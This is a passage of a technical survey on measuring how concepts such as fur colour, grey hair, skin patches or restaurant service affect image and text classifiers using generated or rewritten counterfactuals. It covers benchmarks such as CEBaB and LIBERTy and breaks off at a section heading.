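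People are better judges of what other people see, and their ratings are fairly inexpensive. The 520,000 ratings for the transects took about ten hours and cost roughly $6,200, at 1.2 cents each. But raters answer only the questions on the form, which is why the earrings went unrecorded. They also can't report changes too faint to see, which a classifier may still respond to. And when an audit treats their judgments of gender as the truth, any tendency they have to judge gender by hair length affects which of the classifier's answers count as errors.

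Looking at the images is the least systematic check, but it revealed the changed mouths, the beards and the earrings. It doesn't measure how often such changes occur, and researchers who expect an edit to change only the intended concept may overlook a small flaw. It is most useful early on, when researchers can still add a question about earrings to the form.

### The generator's habits or the classifier's

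Many medical researchers use generated images to find out what would make a classifier predict a disease. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) objects that this explains one black box with another. When a generated image changes the classifier's decision, the image may show what the classifier relies on, but it may also reflect the generator's model of a normal image or an artefact of the search.

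The objection applies to the explanation of the result, but not to the measurement itself. If a classifier gives two images different scores, it is responding to some difference between them, even if the images are generated. But that difference may not be the concept the auditor meant to test, and the classifier may never receive such images in use. Balakrishnan and colleagues address the first problem by having people rate the images. They argue that the generator need not be perfect if people record what it actually changed. Denton and colleagues compare two generated images, which accounts for artefacts common to both, but not for an unintended change in only one, such as an added beard.

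Kelly and colleagues alter images without a generator. For a brain scan that the classifier labels healthy, they find the most similar scan that it labels diseased and identify a minimal set of pixels sufficient for that label. They then gradually shift the pixel values in a small region of the healthy scan towards the values in that set until the classifier's decision changes. In tests on 560 brain scans and 277 pictures of skin lesions, the altered images stayed closer to the originals than images produced by generators did.

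This removes the generator's biases, but the method cannot estimate the effect of glasses or hair length. It searches for a small change that flips a decision, like the loan explanations of Wachter and colleagues, and the resulting patch of altered pixels need not correspond to anything a person can name. The altered scan may also look unlike anything in the classifier's training data. Kelly and colleagues accept this because they want to expose the classifier's behaviour, not to simulate a disease.

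For some concepts, an auditor can take a second photograph of the same person instead of generating one. Denton and colleagues mention a 2017 project in which Kerry Rodden compared a gender classifier's output for real pictures of the same person with different hair lengths and expressions. An auditor could photograph a few dozen volunteers with and without glasses, measure the effect on the classifier, and check whether a generator's edits of the same people produce the same effect. This would not validate the generator's edits of age or skin colour, which volunteers cannot change for a photograph, but a generator that failed on glasses would be a poor choice for either.

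## Fur colour by degrees, and other continuous concepts

Unlike wearing glasses, hair colour varies continuously. To measure its effect with the methods described so far, an auditor has to choose two shades to compare, and the result depends on the choice. In *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, Penzel and Denzler (2025) imagine an age classifier looking at a young person whose brown hair gradually turns grey and then white. The predicted age may rise as the hair turns grey and fall again once it is completely white, because some young people dye their hair platinum blonde. Comparing brown with white would then show hardly any effect, while comparing brown with grey would show a large one. Similarly, if a moderate dose of a drug helps patients but a very high dose cancels the benefit, a trial that compares only the very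 high dose with no dose will show no benefit.

Goyal and colleagues' formula for concepts with several values compares each value with all the others, so it could reveal that grey is unusual. But it treats the values as unordered labels, so it can't show where between brown and white the classifier's output changes direction.

### Raising the guidance scale step by step

Penzel and Denzler start from one photograph and make a series of versions in which the concept changes by degrees. They use a diffusion model from 2024 that edits a photograph according to a written instruction, such as "change the fur color to black". The editor uses the guidance formula given earlier, here rearranged with s = 1 + w:

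$$\bar e(z_t, c) = e(z_t, \varnothing) + s\,\big[e(z_t, c) - e(z_t, \varnothing)\big]$$

Here z_t is the noisy image at step t, in compressed form, and c is the instruction. The guidance scale s multiplies the difference that the instruction makes to the predicted noise. At s = 1 the editor uses the noise it predicts with the instruction, and at s = 10 it makes that difference ten times as large.

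For a photograph of a dog, they raise the guidance scale s from 1.05 to 14.7 in steps of 0.15, producing 92 pictures with progressively darker fur, and run the classifier on each one. The editor's second guidance scale controls how closely the result resembles the original photograph. They keep it fixed, after finding that it mainly affects how far s must rise before the classifier changes its decision.

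### The expected property gradient magnitude

To summarise the resulting curve in one number, Penzel and Denzler use the expected property gradient magnitude, the average absolute change in the classifier's output per step:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[|\nabla_X f|\big] = \int |\nabla_x f(I_x)|\,p(x)\,dx \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\nabla f_i|$$

X is the concept, I_x is the image in which it has the value x, and p(x) is the probability density of that value. The approximation uses n images at equally spaced values of x instead of the integral. The gradient at image i is half the difference between the classifier's outputs for the two neighbouring images, (f_{i+1} − f_{i−1})/2. The first and last images have only one neighbour, so their gradients are the full difference between their output and that neighbour's.

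Two series of five images show how this works.

| Classifier's outputs | Absolute gradients | Score | Last output minus first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.8 |
| 0.1, 0.5, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.4, 0, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.32 | 0 |

The second series behaves like the age classifier with the greying hair. Its endpoints are equal, so comparing only those two values would miss the effect, but it scores higher than the first series. The middle gradient is 0 because the outputs on either side of the peak are equal. Comparing the outputs on either side of each point would also miss most of a rapid zigzag, so for such curves Penzel and Denzler use the difference between adjacent outputs instead.

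If the concept has only two values, the series has two images, I₀ and I₁. Both gradients are then the difference between the two outputs, and the score becomes

$$\tfrac12\big(|f(I_1)-f(I_0)| + |f(I_1)-f(I_0)|\big) = |f(I_1)-f(I_0)|$$

This is the absolute value of the ICaCE. Penzel and Denzler therefore present their score as an extension of the CaCE, but the two agree in size only if the concept moves the output in the same direction for every image. If it adds 0.4 for one image and subtracts 0.4 for another, the CaCE is 0 and the average magnitude is 0.4. The score can thus reveal opposite effects that cancel in the CaCE, but meaningless fluctuations no longer cancel either. An output that drifts up and down by 0.01 per image with no net change also has a score of about 0.01.

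### Why a tiny response can be significant

Noise alone can produce a high score, so Penzel and Denzler add a permutation test. They shuffle the order of the classifier's outputs 10,000 times and compute the score each time. They call the response significant if the original score is unusual among the shuffled ones (p < 0.01).

A gradual response usually passes this test because its score is unusually low, and the two-sided test counts unusually low scores as well as unusually high ones. The outputs 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 score 0.20. In the order 0.3, 0.9, 0.7, 0.1, 0.5 they score 0.34, because very different outputs are now side by side. Five images are too few for a useful test, but with 92 images almost no shuffle is as smooth as a gradual response.

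The size of the response does not affect whether a score is significant. Dividing every output by 1,000 turns the two scores into 0.00020 and 0.00034, but the original order remains just as unusual. One network in the experiments below has a significant score of only 0.00004.

A significant test result does not show that a network has learned to use a concept. In a study of grey hair, Penzel and Denzler tested eight networks that started from random weights, once before training and once after each of 100 rounds of training. For four of the eight, all 101 tests were significant, including the one before training, when the network could not have learned anything about hair or age. Neighbouring images in the series look almost the same, so the output of almost any network will change smoothly between them.

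### Cats and dogs

The main experiment uses photographs of cats and dogs. Penzel and Denzler used a vision-language model to sort the photographs by whether the animal has dark fur, then trained three copies of a small network. One learned from all the photographs, one only from dark cats and light dogs, and one only from light cats and dark dogs. The first was about 90% accurate on every set of test images. The other two were more than 92% accurate on images with the same bias as their training data. On images with the opposite bias, their accuracy fell to 46% and 48%, slightly worse than guessing.

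They then darkened the fur of one light-coloured dog. The two biased networks changed their decision as the fur darkened, but the unbiased one did not. Yet the scores were nearly equal, at 0.0099 for the unbiased network, 0.0109 for the one trained on dark cats and 0.0110 for the one trained on dark dogs. Anyone who saw only these scores would conclude that all three networks depend on fur colour about equally.

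There are 91 steps between the 92 images, so a score of 0.0099 means that the unbiased network's output moved by about 0.90 in total. But this network always classified the animal as a dog, so its score for "cat" stayed between 0 and 0.5 and must have gone both up and down. The biased networks' outputs moved by about 0.99 and 1.00 in total, and at least part of that movement took them across the threshold. Reporting the difference between the highest and lowest output alongside the average step would make this visible.

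Penzel and Denzler repeated the test with ten light dogs made darker and ten dark cats made lighter.

| Images | Unbiased network | Trained on dark cats | Trained on dark dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dog | 0.0099 | 0.0109 | 0.0110 |
| Ten dogs | 0.0060 | 0.0086 | 0.0089 |
| Ten cats | 0.0064 | 0.0121 | 0.0108 |

The biased networks score between 44% and 89% higher than the unbiased one, compared with about 10% higher for the single dog. These scores are computed from the average of the curves for ten images. Averaging the curves first cancels many of the random ups and downs, which probably explains the clearer separation. But it would also cancel real effects in opposite directions, so the score loses one of its advantages over the CaCE. On average, again only the two biased networks changed their decision. Penzel and Denzler picked these images and checked by eye that the edits mainly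 affected the fur, so the results don't show how often the editor fails.

The same editor failed when asked to darken or brighten the background without changing the fur. In one example, the animal changed but the background barely did. In another, the background changed as requested, but so did the whole animal. The researchers suspect that such edits were rare in the editor's training data, and see the failures as an instance of the causal hierarchy theorem. For the ten-image background test, they instead used a simple filter that darkens or brightens pixels near the edges of the picture. The average decision never changed, but the unbiased network mistook some dogs for cats when the filter was strong. The filter relies on the animal being in the centre, so it may also have altered parts of some animals.

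Other explanation methods were less informative about the same networks. Maps of the important pixels often highlighted the dog's head, which doesn't show whether the network responds to its fur, its ears or its shape. A method that discovers concepts and finds words for them described the most important concept in the network trained on dark cats as "vehicles", and "black" appeared only among the words for the second most important. An auditor who already suspects fur colour will learn more by changing it, but Penzel and Denzler's method can't help an auditor who has no suspicion, because it needs a named concept.

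### Grey hair during training

To see when networks begin to use a concept, Penzel and Denzler trained eight kinds of network to classify CelebA faces as young or old. They trained each kind twice, once from random weights and once from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. After every round of training, they measured the network's response to one young person whose hair the editor turned grey-white. Here are the scores for four of the eight networks, averaged over training, along with the number of tests, out of 101, in which the decision changed.

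| Network | Score, pretrained | Changed decisions | Score, random start | Changed decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 0.0319 | 86 | 0.0033 | 5 |
| ResNet18 | 0.0201 | 55 | 0.0038 | 10 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.0178 | 54 | 0.0085 | 55 |
| ConvMixer | 0.0145 | 32 | 0.0114 | 49 |

All eight pretrained networks have higher scores than their counterparts. The two DenseNets have nearly the same final accuracy, 85.8% and 84.2%, so accuracy does not indicate that one responded about ten times as strongly as the other to this person's hair. The last two rows show again that the score and the number of changed decisions can disagree. The response also rose and fell sharply between rounds, even late in training, so a single measurement at the end could be misleading.

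The comparison is based on only one face, though. When Penzel and Denzler repeated it with a second young person, who wore visible makeup, hardly any network responded to grey hair, pretrained or not. They suggest that makeup, which is correlated with youth in CelebA, may have outweighed the hair. The difference between the two faces is not surprising, since grey hair changed the decision for only about a third of people in the tests by Bjøru and colleagues. These experiments also did not produce the reversal that motivates the method. The score for "young" fell as the hair became greyer, often quite suddenly, and there is no report of it rising again when the hair was white.

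### Skin patches and rotating toys

The remaining experiments do not use a generator. In the first, networks distinguish harmless moles from melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Many photographs of moles in a public archive show large coloured patches next to the mole, because doctors in one study of children had placed them there. Penzel and Denzler trained one set of networks on data in which half the harmless moles had such patches, and another on data without any. They then blended patches of gradually increasing opacity into ten pictures of melanoma, using five different patches for each picture.

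| Network | Trained with patches | Trained without patches |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.00531 | 0.00061 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.00495 | 0.00018 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 0.00519 | 0.00001 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.00208 | 0.00016 |

The score separates biased from unbiased networks far better here than it did for fur colour, by a factor of almost nine for ResNet18 and more for the others. With patches visible, all the biased networks except ViT-B/16 reclassified the melanomas as harmless on average. The cleaner intervention can't explain all of the improvement, because the task is also different, but blending does leave the rest of the image unchanged, which no editor can do reliably. However, real photographs either contain a patch or don't, so the intermediate images, with their half-transparent patches, show how the network responds to inputs it will never receive.

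The last experiment uses CLIP, a network that measures how well an image matches a text. Penzel and Denzler put a toy elephant, a toy giraffe and a toy stegosaurus on a turntable, photographed each through a full rotation, and compared the photographs with ten descriptions of each animal. CLIP matched every toy to the right animal at every angle, but the strength of the match varied. For the stegosaurus, the match was strongest from the side and weakest from the front or back. The scores were about 0.001 per photograph, and all were significant. Penzel and Denzler also rendered a computer model of a frog at every degree of rotation about three axes, and found that the match was weaker when the frog was upside down.

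Two values are not enough to measure the effect of a concept like rotation. After a full turn the toy is back where it started, so comparing only the first and last photographs would show no effect of orientation. Rotation also has a natural unit, the degree, which is always the same size, unlike a step on the guidance scale.

| Experiment | Source of the images | Learned generator |
|---|---|---|
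| Fur colour | Diffusion editor | Yes |
| Background of one dog | Diffusion editor | Yes |
| Background of ten dogs and ten cats | Filter that changes pixels near the edges | No |
| Grey hair | Diffusion editor | Yes |
| Skin patches | Real patches blended into photographs | No |
| Toy animals | Camera and turntable | No |
| Frog | Rendering of a 3D model | No |

### What a step of guidance is worth

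The score's formula assumes equally spaced values of the concept, but the editor provides equally spaced values of the guidance scale. Penzel and Denzler acknowledge that the two differ. With the same instruction and settings, fur begins to darken earlier in some photographs than in others, and the networks' decisions change at different points.

In *UniSlider*, Serrano-Lozano, Ceylan and colleagues (2026) study this problem in image editing more generally. They examined six other ways of controlling the strength of an edit and described three faults: dead zones, where raising the strength has almost no visible effect; jumps, where a small increase changes a great deal; and reversals, where a higher strength partly undoes the edit. They did not test the editor that Penzel and Denzler use, but they found that methods that control strength through the sampling process, as guidance does, were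 less reliable than methods trained to control it.

Dead zones and jumps can leave the score almost unchanged. If an editor does nothing for two steps and then makes the whole change in the next two, the outputs 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 might become 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9. The absolute gradients are then 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and their average is still 0.20. As long as the concept never moves backwards and the steps are small, the score is roughly the sum of the output's absolute changes divided by the number of steps, even if the editor spreads the change unevenly. Uneven steps do distort the shape of the curve, which makes any statement about how grey hair must be before a decision changes less reliable. Reversals are worse, because the output then passes through the same range more than once.

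The range affects the score much more. In a colorectal cancer slide from *SCALE* (2026), which edits microscope images of tissue, raising the edit strength from 0 to 40% increased a classifier's probability for the target class from 0.021 to 0.999, and going on to 100% left it near its maximum. If the probability rises steadily and each step is ten percentage points, the average change per step for the same classifier and concept is 0.978/4 = 0.24 when the series stops at 40%, but only 0.978/10 = 0.10 when it continues to 100%.

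Comparisons between concepts are therefore unreliable. Suppose an editor's highest setting darkens fur by 160 levels of brightness but a background by 40, and a classifier's output changes by 0.005 per level for both. The output changes by 0.8 for fur and 0.2 for the background, so fur scores four times as high, although the classifier is equally sensitive to both. Penzel and Denzler report scores at least ten times higher for fur than for background in their single photograph, and part of that gap could come from unequal changes in brightness. The hair series stops at a guidance scale of 9.75 because higher settings produced artefacts, so its scores are not comparable with those for fur either. Denton and colleagues had the same problem with steps of length 1 in a GAN's latent space. Comparisons between networks are much more reliable, since every network receives the same images.

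A higher guidance scale can also amplify unrequested changes, as it did in the tests in *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction*. A curve may then bend because the concept has reached its limit, or because the rest of the picture has begun to change. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) replaces the single scale with a separate weight for each attribute, so a user can, for example, strengthen a smile without equally strengthening the edits to gender and age. However, these weights are still generator settings and don't measure how much the person in the picture is smiling.

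### Measuring the concept in each image

A more direct remedy is to measure how much of the concept each generated image contains. If x_i is the measured amount in image i, and it never moves backwards, the average change in the classifier's output per unit of the concept is

$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n-1} |f_{i+1}-f_i|}{|x_n - x_1|}$$

In the example with fur and background, this gives 0.8/160 = 0.005 and 0.2/40 = 0.005, the correct result. For fur colour, x could be the average brightness of the animal's pixels. No one seems to have combined such a measurement with Penzel and Denzler's score, and no direct successor to their method seems to have appeared in 2026. However, several related projects supply the necessary parts.

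Serrano-Lozano and colleagues measure how different each edited image looks from the original, using a network whose scores correlate at 0.86 with people's judgements of how large an edit is. They train their editor so that this distance grows evenly, then choose the remaining settings so that equal steps produce nearly equal visible changes. Choosing new settings without the training can make the results worse. For one existing editor, it increased a measure of reversals by 34% because it placed more images in the range where the edit reversed. A more basic limitation for measuring a concept is that the method evens out the total visible change, so an edit that first darkened a dog's fur and then turned the grass brown could look perfectly even.

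*FreeSliders* (2025) measures the named concept itself, using a score such as CLIP's for how well an image matches it. The method finds the point beyond which the concept no longer increases usefully and spaces the images evenly up to that point. This is closer to what the formula above requires. But CLIP, like the attribute classifiers that check edited faces, may have learned correlations of its own.

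Medical images often allow better measurements. *CPathOGen* (2026) generates pairs of tissue images from the same initial noise, changes one property, such as a feature of the cell nuclei, by a stated amount, and then verifies the change in the generated image. *Causal-Adapter* edits brain scans to have a requested brain or ventricular volume, and uses separately trained networks to estimate how far the result is from that volume. *SCALE* records the target concept's activation alongside the classifier's output. In its colorectal example, the activation was 2.29 at 40% strength and 6.33 at full strength, so the first 40% of the range produced about 36% of the change. Without these measurements, one could not know that the steps were roughly equal in this case.

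One can also build the unit into the generator's controls. Atad, Schinz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Medical Image Classification and Regression using Diffusion Autoencoder*, do this for fractures of the spine, which radiologists grade from 0 to 3. They encode each scan as a latent vector and find the flat boundary between fractured and healthy vertebrae. The signed distance of a vector w from this boundary is

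$$\mathrm{dist}(w) = \frac{n\cdot w + b}{\lVert n\rVert}$$

where n is the direction perpendicular to the boundary and b a constant. A linear regression then converts distance into grade. Running the conversion backwards tells them how far to move a vector to produce, say, a grade 3 fracture, so each step corresponds to one clinical grade. Only 220 of their 1,248 images of fractures have a grade, and a step from 1 to 2 need not involve the same damage as a step from 2 to 3. But a radiologist would at least know what "one step" means. Atad and colleagues use this to explain a classifier built on the same latent vectors, and one could send the same images to any other classifier.

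### Where a classifier fails

An average per step says little about where on the scale the trouble starts. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, therefore record a failure point, the lowest strength at which a classifier first gives the wrong label:

$$s^* = \min\{s : f(X(s)) \neq c\}$$

X(s) is the image with a disturbance of strength s, and c is its correct class. To vary the strength, they train a small set of additional weights, θ_add, for each combination of class and disturbance, and add them to the diffusion model's own weights θ in different amounts:

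$$\theta^* = \theta + s\,\theta_{\mathrm{add}}$$

Dünkel and colleagues produced about 192,000 images with 14 disturbances, from heavy snow to cartoon style, and tested more than 40 classifiers. Snow caused failures gradually, but in cartoon style many classifiers failed at around the same strength, 1.5. The researchers suggest that some classifiers may have started labelling the images as comic books, which is one of the possible labels. In painting style, one vision transformer did better than its competitors at low strengths and worse at high ones, so a test at a single strength could have ranked it above or below them.

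For cats and dogs, too, the change of decision was more informative than the average step. Another advantage of a failure point is that it stays the same when the series is extended beyond it. It still depends on the generator's scale, so a failure point of 1.5 for snow is not comparable with one of 1.5 for cartoons. At high strengths the original object may disappear, and the classifier is then right to change its answer. Dünkel and colleagues filter out such images automatically, and a user study found that about 1% of the remaining images no longer showed the right class. They also warn that other features that accompany the disturbance in the generator's training data may cause failures.

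### Facial symmetry on a fixed scale

An experimenter who can build the image from a geometric model doesn't need to measure the concept afterwards. In *Facing Asymmetry*, Büchner, Penzel and colleagues (2024) did this for classifiers that recognise emotions in faces. They were concerned about patients with facial palsy, who can move only one side of the face normally. On photographs of people asked to look happy, a group of these classifiers was right for 97% of healthy volunteers and 58% of patients. But the two groups were photographed with different cameras, and the patients may have differed in other ways.

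They therefore rendered faces from a 3D model in which a number s multiplies the movement of the left half. At s = 1 both halves show the full expression, and at s = 0 the left half stays neutral. For 200 artificial people, they varied s in ten equal steps and also simulated the expression forming over three seconds, while keeping the person, lighting and camera fixed. All 17 classifiers, for all six emotions, gave higher average scores to more symmetrical faces. The largest effect, for surprise, was 0.0373, which means each step towards symmetry raised the output by 3.7 percentage points on average.

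Büchner and colleagues average the signed gradients, which Penzel and Denzler later replaced with absolute values. In a signed average, almost all the values between the two ends of the curve cancel, so the score is close to an ordinary CaCE divided by the number of steps. It would miss a reversal such as 0.1, 0.5, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1, whose gradients of 0.4, 0.4, 0, −0.4 and −0.4 average to 0. However, the signed score shows the direction of the effect and accumulates less noise than the absolute score, so it makes sense to report both.

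Even with equal steps, it is still unclear what the experiment measures. The rendered faces look different from photographs, and Büchner and colleagues note that their model leaves out some effects of nerve damage, such as involuntary movements. They also chose each expression to give the classifier's highest possible output at full symmetry, so almost any change to the face would tend to lower that output. Freezing half of a smile also makes the face smile less as well as making it less symmetrical. One could separate these two effects by comparing a face that smiles fully on one side with a face that smiles half as strongly on both, and their grid of images already contains both kinds.

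## Restaurant reviews and CVs, where estimates for text are tested

A person can rewrite a sentence to change one concept, but can't photograph the same face thirty years younger. For example, if a restaurant review complains about a rude waiter, a person can write what the same customer might have written about a friendly one. Running a classifier on both texts gives a reference value for the ICaCE, the effect of changing the concept in one input.

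### Reviews that people rewrote

Abraham and colleagues built their dataset CEBaB on this idea in 2022. They took 2,299 reviews of 1,084 restaurants from the website OpenTable and paid crowdworkers to edit them. For each edit, the worker had to make one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) positive or negative, or remove any mention of it, and leave everything else as it was. For example, in "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter", the worker might make the waiter friendly. With the edits, the dataset contains 15,089 texts.

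Five crowdworkers then labelled each aspect of each text as positive, negative or unknown, and five rated the whole text from one to five stars. The majority label matched the intended label for 99% of the edits. This check covers only the four aspects, so it would miss an edit that made the food sound worse and also made the writing angrier.

People also rated the edited reviews, so CEBaB shows how much each aspect affects readers' ratings as well as a classifier's. The table gives the average change in stars when an aspect goes from negative to positive. The classifier is BERT, a language model from 2018, which Abraham and colleagues trained to predict the rating.

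| Aspect | Change in readers' ratings | Change in BERT's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

They consider the two columns well aligned. The order is the same in both, but BERT's response to service is about 45% larger than the readers'.

### The error of an explanation

An explanation method has to predict such effects without seeing the edited review. Its error is the average distance between its predictions and the reference effects:

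$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,\,x')\in D}\mathrm{dist}\big(f(x')-f(x),\ M(x,c')\big)$$

Here D is the set of test pairs, x is a review, x′ is the version in which the concept has the value c′, and M(x, c′) is the method's prediction. A classifier gives every class a score, so both effects are lists of numbers. Abraham and colleagues compare the lists in three ways. The L2 distance depends on both direction and size, the cosine distance only on direction, and the norm difference only on size.

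Suppose a classifier has the classes negative, neutral and positive, and that making the waiter friendly changes its scores by (−0.20, −0.10, 0.30). A method predicts (−0.30, 0.10, 0.20). The L2 distance is √(0.01 + 0.04 + 0.01) = 0.24 and the cosine distance is 0.21. The norm difference is 0 because both vectors have length √0.14, even though the prediction has the wrong sign for the neutral class.

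Abraham and colleagues tested six published methods, including ConExp and TCAV, against a simple baseline. To predict the effect of a friendly waiter, the baseline picks another customer's review that describes a friendly waiter and has the same labels for food, ambiance and noise. It then subtracts the original review's score from the match's score. The baseline did best overall, even though the two reviews may describe different restaurants in different styles. Only two of the six methods, INLP and S-Learner, equalled it on any of the three distances. INLP removes the directions that encode a concept from the classifier's internal representation. S-Learner predicts the classifier's output from the labels of all four aspects.

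TCAV does not receive the concept's new value, and INLP can only estimate the effect of removing a concept, whereas the baseline receives the new value and uses predicted labels for every aspect. Some of the poor results therefore come from using methods to estimate effects they were not designed to estimate.

### Rewriting and matching

In 2023, Gat and colleagues replaced the crowdworkers with ChatGPT, which rewrote the reviews from instructions alone or with three examples. They also trained a smaller model, T5, on pairs of reviews and human edits.

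A cheaper alternative is an improved form of matching that needs ChatGPT only during training. An encoder turns each review into a list of numbers, and the best match is the review with the required concept value whose list is most similar to the original's. The encoder is trained to put a review closest to ChatGPT's counterfactual versions of it, next closest to other reviews with the right labels, further from rewrites that change the wrong aspect, and furthest from everything else.

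The table gives errors on CEBaB, averaged over the three distances, 24 concept changes and five classifiers. The last column averages the predictions from ten rewrites or ten matches.

| Method | One counterfactual | Ten counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| T5 trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT with three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT with instructions only | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Matching, encoder trained on counterfactuals | 0.52 | 0.46 |
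| Matching on predicted labels | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Matching, encoder trained to predict stars | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Random review with the new concept value | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Rewriting has slightly more than half the error of matching. Much of the gap arises because the encoder has to find a match among only about 730 reviews. When Gat and colleagues added the human edits to this pool, their encoder's error fell to 0.09, but an auditor doesn't have such edits in practice.

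Matching is up to 1,000 times faster than rewriting with a language model, and the texts can stay on the auditor's computer. It requires a pool of texts labelled with the concept, although a language model can supply the labels. Rewriting with instructions alone needs no labelled data, but every explanation requires a new call to the model. T5 costs less to run than ChatGPT but is still much slower than matching, and someone must first pay for the human edits it learns from.

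These results come from the 2023 version of ChatGPT and classifiers no newer than Llama 2, so we can infer little about current models from the exact errors. One difficulty would remain even with a better language model. Gat and colleagues consider a patient whose cough may have caused a sore throat. They asked GPT-4 to rewrite the text with a weaker cough and mentioned that this could affect the throat. One rewrite left the throat much as it was, and another made it less sore. Estimating the cough's total effect requires the throat to improve in the rewrites as often as it does in real patients, and the researchers acknowledge that a language model may get this frequency wrong.

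### Ranking concepts by their true effects

Gat and colleagues also propose a minimum requirement for explanations, which they call order-faithfulness. Let S(C) be the importance that a method gives to a change in concept C, averaged over datasets from the same process. The method is order-faithful if, for any two changes,

$$S(C_1) > S(C_2)\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \mathrm{CaCE}_f(C_1) > \mathrm{CaCE}_f(C_2)$$

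Suppose an employer wants to know whether a hiring classifier relies more on experience or on gender. If the explanation ranks experience first but gender has the larger effect, the employer may keep a classifier that should be scrapped. They argue that an explanation that ranks concepts in the wrong order does not describe how the classifier reaches its decisions, whatever its other merits.

The requirement applies to the order of a method's scores, not their scale. A method that returns 30 and 10 for effects of 0.3 and 0.1 satisfies it, so the requirement suits methods such as TCAV, whose scores are not effects. But a method that reverses effects of 0.301 and 0.300 violates it, even though the error would hardly mislead anyone.

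Gat and colleagues prove that no method that relies only on observed data can always meet the requirement. For any process that produces texts, they construct a slightly different one with an additional hidden common cause. The observed texts look the same, but for some classifier two effects have the opposite order in the new process. The method has the same data in both cases, so it returns the same ranking, which must be wrong in one of them.

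They also prove that methods based on approximate counterfactuals are always order-faithful, but the proof assumes that the approximations produce the right score on average. If a language model asked to make the service in a review good always made it exceptional, the estimated effect of service would be too large, and averaging more rewrites would not help. *TimeSAE* (2026), which applies order-faithfulness to classifiers of time series such as sensor readings, guarantees the correct order only when the errors are small enough compared with the effects. Whether two concepts keep their order depends on how the errors compare with the gap between their effects. If the true effects are 0.30 and 0.25, an error of 0.04 in each can produce estimates of 0.26 and 0.29, which reverses the order.

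### Both texts from a known process

CEBaB's reference values depend on how well a crowdworker imagined another review. For LIBERTy, published in January 2026, Toker and colleagues instead defined the whole process that produces the texts, so that they could compute each counterfactual. They begin with a structural causal model, a set of equations for the concepts. In the dataset of CVs, for instance, education is

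$$E = \mathrm{round}\big(0.4\,(G + R + A) + \varepsilon_E\big)$$

limited to values from 0 (high school) to 3 (doctorate). G is gender (0 for female, 1 for male), R is race, coded from 0 to 3, A is the age group, coded from 0 to 2, and ε_E is noise. Similar equations determine the other concepts and, finally, the quality of the applicant.

The example below changes the gender of an invented applicant. The noise stays the same, and the program recomputes every concept that gender influences. The numbers in brackets are the results before rounding.

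| Concept | Noise | Original | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | – | Female | Male |
| Race | – | Hispanic | Hispanic |
| Age | – | 33–44 | 33–44 |
| Education | 0.50 | Bachelor's (1.30) | Master's (1.70) |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.25 | Medium (0.95) | Medium (1.40) |
| Work experience | 0.10 | 6–10 years (0.90) | 6–10 years (1.20) |
| Volunteering | −0.10 | No (0.40) | Yes (0.60) |
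| Certificates | 0.00 | No (0.30) | No (0.45) |
| Quality | 0.40 | Potential hire (1.00) | Recommended (1.60) |

GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, then writes a personal statement from each list of concepts. It also receives a template, an outline taken from a real text, and a persona, which supplies invented details such as a family anecdote. Both versions use the same template and persona. Toker and colleagues remove randomness from the writing by setting GPT-4o's temperature to zero, so it always picks the most likely next word. Without the templates and personas, this setting would produce only one text for each combination of concepts, and all the texts would sound alike.

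LIBERTy contains three datasets of this kind.

| Dataset | Text | What the classifier predicts | Concepts | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease detection | Post in a medical forum | Migraine, sinusitis or influenza | Seven symptoms | 932 |
| CV screening | Personal statement | One of three levels of quality | Eight, including race, education and certificates | 998 |
| Workplace violence | Interview of a nurse by the HR department | No, verbal or physical violence | Seven, including gender, department and seniority | 1,317 |

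The templates for the forum posts come from Reddit, and those for the CVs come from 342 real personal statements. Toker and colleagues adapted the causal graph for workplace violence from a survey of nurses in Minnesota. In the medical data, the disease causes the symptoms, so removing a fever from the process does not change the disease, although it may well change a classifier's diagnosis.

The equations greatly simplify reality. For example, they code race as a number from 0 to 3, and each step adds 0.4 to education before rounding. Toker and colleagues reply that they measure how concepts affect a classifier, not people's careers, and that an explanation should describe the classifier correctly whether or not its training data is realistic.

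### Turning order-faithfulness into a score

In LIBERTy, Toker and colleagues turn Gat and his co-authors' requirement into a score between 0 and 1. They take two concept changes to the same text and subtract one effect from the other, then do the same with the two predicted effects. The score is the share of classes for which the two differences have the same sign, averaged over all texts and pairs of changes.

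In the earlier example of the friendly waiter, the effect was (−0.20, −0.10, 0.30) and the prediction was (−0.30, 0.10, 0.20). Suppose that making the restaurant quieter has an effect of (−0.10, 0.05, 0.05) and that the method predicts (−0.10, 0.00, 0.10).

| | Negative | Neutral | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of waiter minus effect of quiet | −0.10 | −0.15 | 0.25 |
| Same difference in the predictions | −0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
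| Same sign? | Yes | No | Yes |

The score for this pair is 2/3. Multiplying all the predictions by ten would leave it unchanged but would greatly increase the L2 distance.

### Which methods came closest

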